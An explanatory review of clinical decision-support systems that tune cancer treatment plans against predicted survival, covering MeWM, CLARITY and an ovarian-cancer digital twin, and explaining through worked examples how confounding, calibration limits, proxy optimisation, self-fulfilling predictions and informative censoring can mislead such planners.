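# Optimising treatment plans against predicted survival with a physician-set threshold: how the proxy can mislead clinical decision support

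## What it means to tune a treatment plan to predicted survival

Clinical decision-support systems are computer programs that help doctors choose tests and treatments. Some rely on a survival model, which estimates how likely a patient is to be alive at a given time. If the model's inputs describe the treatment as well as the patient, a doctor can run it once for each option and compare the estimates. *DeepHazard* (2020), a paper on a neural network for survival data, briefly described predicting a new patient's survival under each strategy and picking the strategy with the highest prediction. Since 2025, several research groups have built systems in which a language model writes the treatment options and a survival model scores them. At least one of these systems then feeds the scores back to the language model so it can write higher-scoring options.

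Such a system directly raises predicted survival. Whether patients also live longer or better depends on how reliable the prediction is for the particular plans the search finds.

### One patient, one search

In an invented example, a surgeon has removed most of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from a 58-year-old woman. Her physician decides that a plan is good enough if it gives her a predicted 70% chance of being alive in a year, and enters that number as the survival threshold.

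The system then proposes three candidate plans, each specifying a complete treatment option with drugs, doses and a schedule. The first is radiotherapy to 60 gray (the unit of radiation dose) with the chemotherapy drug temozolomide, the second is a shorter course to 40 gray with the same drug, and the third is observation alone. The survival model scores them at 61%, 55% and 38%. None meets the threshold, so the scores go back to the proposer, which varies the best plan by adding extra cycles of temozolomide or a second drug. These variations score 64% and 66%. In the third round, a further variation scores 71% and the search stops. The physician reads that plan and approves, changes or rejects it.

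As pseudocode, with the four working parts in capitals:

```
threshold = 0.70                  # the physician sets this
history = empty

repeat
    plans = PROPOSER(patient, history)
    for each plan in plans
        score = PREDICTOR(patient, plan)    # one-year survival
        add (plan, score) to history
    best = SEARCH_RULE(history)             # highest score so far
until STOPPING_RULE(best, threshold)        # score >= threshold,


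# or no rounds left

physician approves, changes or rejects best
```

The limit on rounds matters because a very ill patient may have no plan that reaches 70%. In that case the loop returns the best plan it found, and the physician needs to know that this plan falls short.

The physician sets the threshold before any plan exists, and that threshold determines how long the system keeps searching. Once the search ends, the physician decides whether to approve a plan whose predicted survival already meets the threshold.

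### Survival curves, hazard and censoring

A survival curve, written S(t), gives the probability of living past time t. It starts at 100% and never rises. Researchers can rarely follow every patient until death, so estimating the curve from records takes more than simple counting.

Suppose five patients receive the same treatment. Three die, at months 6, 9 and 30. One is still alive when the study closes at month 36. The fifth moves away at month 8, and nobody learns what happens to her afterwards. Statisticians call the last two observations censored because the time of death is unknown but lies beyond a known date. Counting the patient who moved as a death would put one-year survival at 2 in 5, or 40%. Leaving her out would give 2 in 4, or 50%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts her among the patients at risk only until month 8. Four of the five patients live past month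 6, and two of the three still being followed live past month 9, so the estimate is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.

Restricted mean survival time (RMST) is the average time alive up to a fixed horizon, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that horizon. For the five patients and a horizon of 36 months, the area is 6 + 2.4 + 11.2 + 1.6 = 21.2 months. *CaMeWM* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses RMST to 36 months as the score for comparing treatments of liver tumours. An unrestricted average requires a curve that falls to zero, but in the example an estimated 27% of patients are still alive when the data end, so the rest of the curve would have to be extrapolated. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) objects to mean time to event partly because it cannot account for censoring.

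The hazard is the rate of death at a given moment among the people still alive. With a steady hazard of 4% a month, one-year survival is 0.96 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 61%. Cut the hazard to 3% and it becomes 69%. The most widely used survival model, the Cox model, gives every patient the same baseline hazard h₀(t) and multiplies it by a personal factor:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(risk score of x)

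Here x stands for the patient's characteristics, which can include the treatment. The risk score can rank patients, but it has no unit, and a physician can compare it with a figure such as 70% only after using the baseline hazard to convert it into a probability. This affects what threshold a physician could sensibly set, because in *Medical World Model*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use only a risk score to choose between liver-cancer treatments.

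### A good ranking of patients can hide a bad ranking of treatments

Researchers usually report a survival model's quality as its C-index. Stanford HAI's *machine learning boosts cancer prognosis* explains this as the chance that the model correctly picks which of two randomly selected patients lived longer. A model that orders two of three comparable pairs correctly has a C-index of 0.67. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1.0.

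Calibration is a separate property. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of surviving the year, about 70 of them will survive. A model that overstates every patient's chances by 20 percentage points is badly calibrated, but its C-index does not change because every pair of patients stays in the same order. This error is serious in a loop with a survival threshold, because the model would pass a plan at a predicted 70% when the real chance is 50%.

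Even good calibration and a high C-index together would not show whether a model can correctly compare treatments for one patient, which is what the physician needs, because the C-index compares different patients. An invented example with six patients shows how much the two kinds of comparison can differ. A drug adds two months of life regardless of disease severity, but the model predicts that it takes two months away.

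| Severity | Drug given | Months lived | Months predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Yes | 26 | 22 |
| Mild | No | 24 | 24 |
| Moderate | Yes | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate | No | 16 | 16 |
| Severe | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| Severe | No | 8 | 8 |

Six patients make fifteen pairs. The model correctly ranks the twelve pairs that differ in severity and misranks the three that differ only in treatment. Its C-index is 12/15, or 0.80, but it would recommend against a helpful drug for all six patients.

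That would look strong beside published results. Ding, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, report a C-index of 0.794 for brain tumours, Yang and colleagues 0.752 and Gao and colleagues 0.615. The C-index cannot show whether these models have the direction of treatment effects right, because it mostly measures how well they identify sicker patients. Direct evidence is hard to get from records because, as Gao and colleagues point out, each patient's file shows the treatment given but not how the alternatives would have gone. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of systems that simulate the course of disease, says that survival predictions can assist decisions but that a risk score alone "does not fully answer the intervention question".

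### Learning a rule once, or searching afresh

Much of the evidence on computer-chosen treatment comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains a system to make a series of decisions. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) explains its main terms in a clinical setting. The state is the patient's recorded condition, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. An action is something clinicians do, such as giving fluids. The reward is a number that marks events as good or bad, and training aims to maximise the total. The result is a policy, a rule that maps any state to an action. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most studies of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, the reward stays at zero until treatment ends, then is positive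 if the patient lived and negative if not. Because trial and error on patients would be dangerous, researchers train these systems on past records, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

A policy is optimised in advance, as are the treatment rules in older statistical work. In *On Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes For Maximizing t-Year Survival Probability*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2014) search a family of rules for the one that would keep the most patients alive to year t. That rule then selects a treatment for each new patient from their details. The loop in the pseudocode instead runs a new search for each patient.

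Researchers can run a finished policy over thousands of old records and look for odd recommendations before any patient is exposed to it. A fresh search may arrive at a combination of drugs and doses that no one has examined, and the longer it runs, the more such combinations it tries. Still, both methods try to increase a number, so a badly chosen number will lead to bad recommendations from either, and people planning cancer treatment can learn from failures in sepsis research.

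### Where predicted survival and the patient's interest part

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal. Here, the proxy is predicted survival and the goal is the patient's benefit. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a convenient outcome can be a poor proxy for benefit, and that a policy can exploit whatever its reward leaves out "while remaining mathematically optimal". Predicted survival can diverge from the patient's benefit at three places in the planning loop.

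If 100 patients receive plans with a predicted one-year survival of 71% and 60 are alive after a year, the prediction was 11 percentage points too high. A calibration check on old records may not reveal this error in advance, because it tests the model on the treatments doctors chose at the time, and the optimisation loop may choose different ones.

**Survival and benefit.** Even a perfect prediction of survival can be a poor measure of benefit to the patient. The plan at 71% might add a few weeks of life but cause several months of nausea and hospital visits, and some patients would refuse that trade. One-year survival also does not measure what happens after the first year, so death at month 13 counts the same as ten more years of life.

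A model can be unbiased across all plans and still be too optimistic about nearly every plan that reaches the physician. For example, ten plans might each have a true one-year survival of 60%. If the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest of the ten predictions will be about 68% on average. The search chooses the plan with that prediction, which is highest only because of the model's error.

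More and better data would shrink the errors in predicted survival, including those that the search exploits, but would not fix a target that leaves out what the patient cares about.

### Which parts of the loop exist

None of the published cancer planners found so far stops searching when predicted survival reaches a physician-set threshold. Yang and colleagues build up a liver-cancer treatment over a fixed number of steps and return the plan with the lowest predicted risk. Ding and colleagues, whose system is closest to the pseudocode, feed risk scores back to a language model for three rounds and choose the plan with the lowest score. Gao and colleagues score the available regimens only once.

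In radiotherapy, planners ordinarily stop when a plan meets the clinician's goals, which are set as doses. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (2025) describes how a physician prescribes a dose for the tumour and tolerance doses for the healthy tissue around it, a planner repeatedly refines the plan, and the physician usually judges the result. Language models have begun to take over the refining, and the agent in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025) adjusts the planning constraints round by round. A planning system can calculate the dose that a plan delivers to an organ before treatment starts, but it has no comparable way to check a survival forecast.

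Other systems have some of the pieces:

- *TheraAgent* (2026) revises treatment plans and stops early once the score has met a threshold three rounds running. Its score is a judgement of the plan's quality, with no survival estimate in it.
- The sepsis model of Abdul Rahman and colleagues lets clinicians enter targets for the patient's short-term stability, while the desired final outcome is fixed at survival. The targets steer the doses that the model suggests and do not end a search.
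- A simulation of brain-tumour radiotherapy, *Predictive Digital Twin for Optimizing Patient-Specific Radiotherapy Regimens under Uncertainty* (2023), optimises plans under a cap on total dose and compares survival curves afterwards.
- The University of Pittsburgh's *AI-Driven Precision Dosing and Survival Analytics for Personalized Brain Radiosurgery*, a patent-pending tool, recommends a radiation dose and forecasts survival over periods from one week to ten years. Its public description mentions a feedback loop but no survival threshold.

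The nearest match to a stated survival target is a method for explaining predictions. In *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models*, Kovalev and Utkin (2020) let the user specify a required gain in mean time to the event, then compute the smallest change in the inputs that would produce it. In their example, raising a dose from one tablet to three would have lengthened the predicted time by the required amount. Using the same calculation for a patient not yet treated would amount to planning against a survival threshold, although Kovalev and Utkin do not propose that use.

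No known system stops its search when predicted survival reaches a threshold set by a physician. This conclusion rests on a handful of searches of preprints and the open web, two of them worded to catch patents, which could easily have missed a commercial product or a hospital's in-house tool. No one has reported a trial of the complete loop either, so its likely behaviour has to be inferred from systems that share some of its parts.

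## How current systems propose, simulate and score cancer treatments

MeWM, for liver cancer, and CLARITY, mainly for brain tumours, are the published systems closest to the planning loop. Both simulate the disease after each candidate plan and estimate survival from the simulation. A system for ovarian cancer has a more cautious design: it simulates changes in the patient's record and limits the choice to treatments doctors have given to similar patients.

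### MeWM: generating the scan after liver treatment

In transarterial chemoembolisation (TACE), a doctor threads a catheter into the artery that feeds a liver tumour, injects chemotherapy drugs and blocks the blood supply. The doctor chooses the drugs and the blocking materials, such as Lipiodol (an iodised oil) or gelatin sponge. Yang and colleagues' Medical World Model (MeWM) uses a CT scan taken before treatment to select both.

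GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, first describes the scan and lists drugs and materials that might suit the patient. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, removes combinations that break clinical rules, such as two platinum-based drugs.

A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in small steps, then generates the CT scan the patient might have after a given treatment. Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of scans from before and after real procedures, along with descriptions of what the doctors injected. Another network outlines the tumour in the generated scan. A survival model then computes a risk score from the real and generated scans.

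The search builds several plans in parallel. At each step it tries adding each available drug, generates several scans per option because the diffusion model's output varies, and keeps the option with the lowest average risk. It then replaces the worst plan with a copy of the best one. After a fixed number of drug steps, it does the same for blocking materials, then returns the plan with the lowest risk. Yang and colleagues cap the number of steps to prevent toxicity from building up. Without the cap, the search would keep adding drugs as long as they lowered the risk score.

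Everything after the first stage depends on the generated scans. To test their realism, Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to sort 24 real and 24 generated scans. The radiologists mistook five, seven and six of MeWM's scans for real ones, compared with at most four from the best earlier method, but they still recognised most of MeWM's scans as artificial. A scan could also look realistic but show the wrong treatment effect.

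Part of the diffusion model's training pushes it to generate different scans for different drug combinations and similar scans for combinations that share drugs. This makes the simulation respond to the treatment. But if two treatments have the same effect on a real tumour, the model may still generate different scans for them, and the survival model may then wrongly score one higher.

In the conference version of their paper, Yang and colleagues compare MeWM's C-index of 0.752 with 0.472 for a Cox model that uses measurements from the scans. The Cox model is a very weak baseline because it did worse than random guessing, which would score about 0.5.

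### Agreement with doctors as a measure of quality

Yang and colleagues evaluated the plans themselves by comparing each one with the treatment in the patient's record, which they call the "gold action". Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of recommended items that the doctors used) and recall (the share of the doctors' items that the system recommended).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

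In one of their cases, the recorded treatment was raltitrexed and lobaplatin (both chemotherapy drugs) with Lipiodol and gelatin sponge. A radiologist working without MeWM proposed all four and added a third drug, idarubicin, for a precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/4 and an F1 of 0.89. MeWM left out both idarubicin and the gelatin sponge, for a precision of 3/3, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.86. After seeing MeWM's plan, the radiologist dropped idarubicin but kept the sponge, which matched the record exactly and scored 1.0. The F1 score does not measure whether the patient was better off without idarubicin.

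Across the test cases, the scores in percent were:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own hospital data** | | | |
| Physicians alone | 46.7 | 54.7 | 48.8 |
| Physicians with MeWM | 60.9 | 65.4 | 61.5 |
| MeWM alone | 63.1 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| **Public data** | | | |
| Physicians alone | 66.7 | 78.6 | 71.4 |
| Physicians with MeWM | 76.2 | 85.7 | 80.0 |
| MeWM alone | 72.6 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

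With MeWM's help, physicians' choices matched the recorded treatment more closely, by 12.7 percentage points on the hospital data and 8.6 on the public data. MeWM alone did better than the unaided physicians on the hospital data but worse on the public data, by more than seven points. On both datasets it had higher precision and lower recall than the physicians, so it tended to omit more of the recorded treatment than they did.

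The two halves of the table are based on only about 34 scan pairs and 16 cases, because Yang and colleagues held back a tenth of the 338 scan pairs from the hospital and a fifth of the 78 public cases for testing. They describe the public data as external validation, but they used the other four-fifths of it to tune and validate MeWM.

A larger problem is that F1 measures how well recommendations match the treatments patients received, regardless of how long those patients lived. Yang and colleagues print a sample of the public records in which four patients received the same combination of cisplatin, doxorubicin, mitomycin and Lipiodol. Three died after 4.7, 19.3 and 30.0 months, and the fourth was still alive, or lost to follow-up, at 90.9 months. A system that recommended this combination to all four would have a perfect F1 score on these cases.

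F1 would also fall if a system proposed a better treatment than the one the doctors chose. As Gao and colleagues warn, a generator trained on past records can reproduce how doctors allocated treatments, which would raise F1 even if the generator had learned nothing about the treatments' effects.

Agreement with doctors still has some use, since a plan that shares nothing with normal practice deserves suspicion. But the test by Yang and colleagues shows only that physicians' choices moved closer to those of other physicians. Yang and colleagues go further and describe the result as an improvement in selecting the "optimal" protocol. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that simulate their surroundings, also goes further and presents the same gain as better clinical decision-making.

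### CLARITY: sending the score back to the language model

MeWM's language models draw up the options once, and the search then works through them. In CLARITY, which Ding and colleagues built, the language model writes new plans after seeing how the previous ones scored. A round goes as follows:

1. GPT-5 receives the patient's MRI scan and clinical details, including genetic markers and earlier treatments. It writes several candidate plans with drugs, radiotherapy, doses and numbers of cycles.
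2. An image model compresses the MRI scan into a list of 768 numbers. Another network combines this list with the clinical details, the plan and the time until the next scan, and predicts what the list will look like after treatment.
3. A survival predictor uses the lists from before and after treatment to produce a probability of surviving one year and a separate risk score.
4. The risk scores go into GPT-5's next prompt, with an instruction to change the proposals so that the score falls.

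After K rounds, CLARITY returns the plan with the lowest risk score. A physician who wanted a 70% chance of one-year survival would need the probability from step 3, but the search uses the risk score.

Fixed rules limit what GPT-5 can propose. Radiotherapy doses must be between 40 and 60 gray, certain drug pairs are prohibited except in special circumstances, and each set of proposals must include observation without active treatment. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete rules could lead to poor proposals.

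CLARITY does not generate an image, so one simulation takes about a third of a second, compared with up to 39 seconds for the diffusion model it was tested against. This makes it practical to run several rounds for each patient.

**The mathematics of the search.** Brain-tumour treatment often has several stages, such as radiotherapy followed by chemotherapy and then a different drug when the tumour returns. Ding and colleagues define the cumulative risk of a treatment schedule as

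J(a₁, …, a_H) = r̂₁ + β·r̂₂ + β²·r̂₃ + … + β^(H−1)·r̂_H

Here a₁ to a_H are the treatments at the H stages, r̂₁ to r̂_H are the predicted risks after each, and β is a discount factor that usually gives later risks less weight. With β = 0.9 and invented risks of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, J is 0.8 + 0.54 + 0.405, or about 1.75.

Always taking the schedule with the lowest J so far could end the search too early, before it has tried a better one. Ding and colleagues therefore add a reward for variety:

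maximise over q: −E_q[J] + τ · entropy(q)

In this formula, q assigns a probability to every schedule, and E_q[J] is the average cumulative risk under those probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly q spreads its probability, and τ sets the weight given to entropy. Suppose there are only two schedules, with cumulative risks of 1.0 and 1.2. If τ is 0.2, the best q gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If τ is 0.05, the probabilities become 98% and 2%, and the search rarely tries the second schedule.

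Ding and colleagues treat GPT-5's proposals as samples from q, although CLARITY never calculates q and nothing forces the proposals to follow its formula. They rely on the feedback to move the proposals towards lower risk, and use an instruction to write varied plans in place of the entropy term.

A physician also cannot read J as a chance of survival. The training treats each r̂ as the logarithm of a relative hazard, and adding these logarithms across stages does not give the patient's total hazard.

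Like MeWM's training, CLARITY's shapes the simulated differences between treatments. It pushes the predicted states after two treatments to be about as similar as the treatments' written descriptions. Related drugs often have related effects, but if two regimens have similar descriptions and one works much better, this part of the training will tend to make the simulated difference too small.

### What CLARITY's results measure

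The main data come from 203 brain-tumour patients with 654 follow-up MRI scans. Ding and colleagues report using 75% of the patients for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. These shares add up to 105%, but the test set must contain roughly 30 patients.

CLARITY predicted survival with a C-index of 0.794, compared with 0.713 for the best standard survival model and 0.701 for a re-implementation of MeWM. Ding and colleagues also checked the one-year survival probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient lived, 0 if not). CLARITY scored 0.162. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every patient would score 0.25. Both measures assess predictions only for the treatments patients actually had.

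Ding and colleagues scored treatment choice by F1 against the recorded regimen, as Yang and colleagues had. CLARITY scored 57.1% on the main data, against 46.4% for the best medical language model and 52.8% for a version of CLARITY without the feedback rounds. The lead over the medical model is 10.7 points, although the paper's text gives it as 9.2. The lead was 6.1 points on a second brain-tumour dataset of 298 patients, which Ding and colleagues had not used for training, and 5.2 points on breast-cancer data, for which they trained a separate model.

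They also varied the number of search rounds:

| Rounds (K) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (%) | 53.1 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 55.4 |

Ding and colleagues think the rise confirms that survival feedback improves the plans, and suggest that too many rounds may add noise. They chose three rounds, so the main figure they report is the highest of the four.

Neither the rise nor the fall in F1 shows an effect on survival. More rounds cannot raise the lowest risk score found so far, but they can move F1 in either direction, because the doctors' regimen may not be the one with the lowest predicted risk. If the fourth round replaced a drug the doctors used, F1 would have dropped whether the new drug was better or worse. The pattern resembles over-optimisation, in which further search improves the proxy at the expense of the real goal, but confirming that would require data on patient outcomes.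 With about 30 test patients, a change of 1.7 points may also be due to chance.

One case that Ding and colleagues describe in detail shows how a departure from the doctors' choice can look like insight. The patient's tumour was of a type that usually resists temozolomide. The doctors gave 17 cycles of the drug, while CLARITY recommended stopping after 12 and moving on to bevacizumab. CLARITY could not have recommended 17 cycles, because its prompt allows at most 12 cycles of any drug, yet Ding and colleagues present the earlier stop as superior awareness of the clinical context.

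### A simulated patient with safety gates

*Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for ovarian cancer that puts more limits on the search. The planner is available as a public web application and uses a digital twin, a model that simulates an individual patient. The twin consists of five networks that predict how the patient's recorded condition, including tumour status and physical functioning, will change after a treatment. The data cover 587 patients and 2,552 treatments. Qin and colleagues sorted the treatments into 47 combinations of drug classes and radiation.

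A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses among these combinations. It earns a reward of 1 when a patient becomes tumour-free after a treatment and 0 otherwise, so its target is tumour response, with no direct measure of survival. Three safeguards surround it:

- A support threshold excludes treatments that doctors have rarely chosen for similar patients. Neither MeWM nor CLARITY has an equivalent, although both apply clinical rules.
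- Rule-based gates check the patient's data and block treatments that break a rule.
- Five networks estimate the long-term benefit of each treatment. If their estimates differ too much, the system refers the case to a clinician.

Qin and colleagues tested these safeguards only lightly on the ovarian data. The rules they list for that data check that the cancer stage and tumour status are valid entries, that the patient is between 18 and 90, and that she is well enough to look after herself. These rules screen patients and would allow a harmful treatment combination for any eligible patient. All five methods in the comparison complied fully with the rules, including the worst performers. The system referred 39.9% of the ovarian cases for expert advice, but the responses came from a model that Qin and colleagues had trained earlier to predict treatment outcomes, not from a clinician.

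They compared treatment policies by running each one in the digital twin and adding up the predicted rewards, with each step counting 1% less than the one before. Their method scored 33.26 and the next best scored 14.06, which they describe as a 136% higher predicted benefit. Because the twin was also used in training the policies, an error in it could distort both the recommendations and their scores.

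The total of 33.26 is also suspiciously high. If each step can earn at most 1, reaching that total requires at least 41 treatment steps, whereas the real patients had an average of just over four recorded treatments. Either the simulated treatment went on about ten times as long as real treatment, or the outcome model awarded more than the maximum. Qin and colleagues report that the twin's errors stayed small over five steps, but this is little evidence that they would stay small over forty.

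Qin and colleagues also show five patients from the test data for whom the system's first choice matched the recorded treatment every time. Two of the five still had a tumour at the end of the record, one after only three months. Qin and colleagues say these matches do not prove the original treatments were optimal. Specialists who reviewed the system's reports found the recommendations generally plausible, but the paper gives no figures for this review. It lists the lack of external or prospective validation among its limitations.

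### No evaluation followed patients treated according to the plans

| | Survival prediction | Agreement with recorded treatment | Other evidence | Outcomes under the recommended plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeWM | C-index 0.752 | F1 52.4% and 64.1% | Radiologists judged the realism of scans | Not measured |
| CLARITY | C-index 0.794 | F1 57.1% on the main data | One patient's case described in detail | Not measured |
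| Ovarian-cancer system | Not measured | Five of five example cases | Reward inside the digital twin | Not measured |

The two kinds of evidence in the middle of this table do not show, even together, that a planner benefits patients. A model can predict survival well for patients on the treatments they received, and a planner can often recommend those same treatments, but neither result shows what happens when the planner recommends something else. The record contains the outcome of a recommended treatment only when the patient received that treatment, in which case following the recommendation would have changed nothing. It does not show whether a different treatment would have helped or harmed the patient.

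Gao and colleagues have since used past records to estimate how long liver-cancer patients would live if they received the treatments the team's system chose, but they caution that this estimate does not establish that future patients would benefit.

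## Why an accurate survival prediction can recommend the worse treatment

A survival model learns from records how long patients lived after the treatments their doctors chose, but a planner uses it to predict how long one patient would live under each treatment. The two survival times can differ so much that an accurate model recommends a treatment that is worse for every patient.

Let H be a patient's recorded history, A the treatment and T the survival time. Then p(T | H, A = a) is the distribution of survival times among patients with history H who received treatment a, while p(T | H, do(A = a)) is the distribution if doctors gave treatment a to everyone with history H, whatever they would otherwise have chosen. Ordinary training on records estimates the first, but choosing a treatment requires the second. Gao and colleagues built their liver-cancer planner around this distinction.

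### A regimen that looks better and is worse for everyone

Suppose doctors can treat a cancer with an aggressive regimen or a gentle one. Half the patients are fit and half are frail, but the records do not include fitness. Among fit patients, one-year survival is 80% on the aggressive regimen and 85% on the gentle one. Among frail patients, the rates are 40% and 50%.

Doctors can see who is frail, so they give the aggressive regimen to 80% of the fit patients and only 20% of the frail ones. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

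| Regimen | Fit patients alive at one year | Frail patients alive at one year | All patients alive at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 320 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Gentle | 85 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 285 of 500 (57%) |

The aggressive regimen appears better by 15 percentage points because four-fifths of the patients who received it were fit. This is confounding by indication, the bias that arises when doctors choose treatments according to how ill patients are.

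A model trained on these records would predict 72% survival on the aggressive regimen and 57% on the gentle one for every new patient. With a survival threshold of 70%, the planning loop would accept the aggressive regimen and reject the gentle one. If doctors then gave everyone the aggressive regimen, survival would fall from 64.5% to 60%, whereas giving everyone the gentle regimen would have raised it to 67.5%.

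The usual checks on past data would not reveal the fault. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 72% of the patients with a prediction of 72% survived, as did 57% of those with a prediction of 57%. It also has a higher C-index than a model with the correct figures for treating everyone, 60% and 67.5%. With tied predictions counted as half right, the wrong model scores 0.58 and the correct one would score 0.42 on the same records. The correct model would also look badly calibrated. Collecting more records would only produce the same 72% and 57%.

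Results after the switch could also mislead the hospital. Survival of 60% is well short of the predicted 72%, but above the 57% in the old records for the gentle regimen. Doctors who compared 60% with 57% would conclude that the switch had helped. They would need to compare 60% with the 64.5% survival among all patients before the switch to see the harm.

### The same fault in real prediction models

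Confounding can also make a useful treatment look harmful, as it may in septic shock, where the sickest patients tend to get the most drugs. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model based on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Stopping her tablets would be a mistake, because earlier high blood pressure, which the model does not include, probably led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised the patients' risk.

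Training a model only on treated patients does not solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of prognostic models for ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such data include no outcomes without ECMO for comparison.

A model can also leave treatment out and predict survival under whatever care past patients received. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, give the example of a cancer patient with a predicted two months to live. If the patients in the training data had minimal treatment, a much heavier treatment might extend her life, but if they had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care might spare her needless suffering. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the doctor has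 to know how past patients were treated to interpret it.

Nyberg and colleagues also construct a mathematical example in which the prediction is perfectly calibrated and the decision-maker is fully rational but is wrong about the average treatment in the past. Seeing the prediction leads this decision-maker to abandon the better treatment. Telling them the past average corrects the choice.

### Asthma and pneumonia

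The best-known medical example dates from the mid-1990s, when a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

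Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the care that kept that risk low.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, their AUC (the C-index for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. The researchers assumed that the networks, too, had learned that asthma was protective. They knew ways to correct this, but could not see what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing a single weight.

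Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and they suspect that early, aggressive care explains these patterns too.

These repairs depend on someone noticing a result that contradicts medical knowledge. Any doctor would question a prediction that asthma protects people with pneumonia, but a prediction that one chemotherapy combination beats another by 15 points could be just as wrong without looking odd.

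### Harmful predictions that come true

Researchers caught the asthma pattern before the model reached patients. If a faulty model does reach them, its accuracy may stay high or even improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows.

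Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

To illustrate what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose the two groups are the same size and radiotherapy does not affect survival in patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Before the model | After the model |
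|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 25% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 55% | 47.5% |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The AUC rises because the gap between the groups has widened. Someone monitoring only the AUC would think the model had improved, even though 15 in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours were dying within six months for lack of treatment.

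Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting in which patients fall into two groups and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The new rule treats only the group whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, and the proportions of the two groups stay the same. If the predicted outcome is survival and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall after the model comes into use. The model does harm if doctors used to treat everyone, because patients with the worse prognosis lose an effective treatment. If doctors used to treat no one, the same rise in AUC accompanies a benefit, because some patients gain a treatment. In simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme.

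A calibration check would find an error in the radiotherapy example, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 25% survive. But a model that helps patients also loses calibration, because more of them survive than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if doctors' treatment choices do not change, or change only where treatment has no effect. A model that stays calibrated is therefore useless for choosing treatments.

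In practice, cancer planners compare many treatments, and doctors have rarely treated all patients alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work, so their proof doesn't show how often a cancer planner would cause this kind of harm. But the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites medical research in which self-fulfilling predictions affected survival through decisions about resuscitation. If doctors withhold resuscitation because they expect a patient to die, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction.

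Retraining on the new records may not help either, because once every patient in the fit-and-frail example receives the aggressive regimen, the hospital collects no more data on the gentle one.

### Patients who disappear and patients who must survive

Informative censoring of survival times can cause a further problem, even when fit and frail patients receive the same treatments. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that patients who leave a study have the same prospects as those who stay. Censoring is informative when this assumption is false, for example because patients stop attending when they become too ill to travel.

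Suppose 100 patients start the aggressive regimen. After six months, 20 of them are too ill to keep coming, and all 20 die at home before the year ends without the hospital finding out. Another 16 die under observation in the second half of the year. True one-year survival is 64%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 64 out of 80, or 80%. If survival on the gentle regimen is also 64% and the hospital records every death, the aggressive regimen will look 16 points better only because 20 of its deaths are missing.

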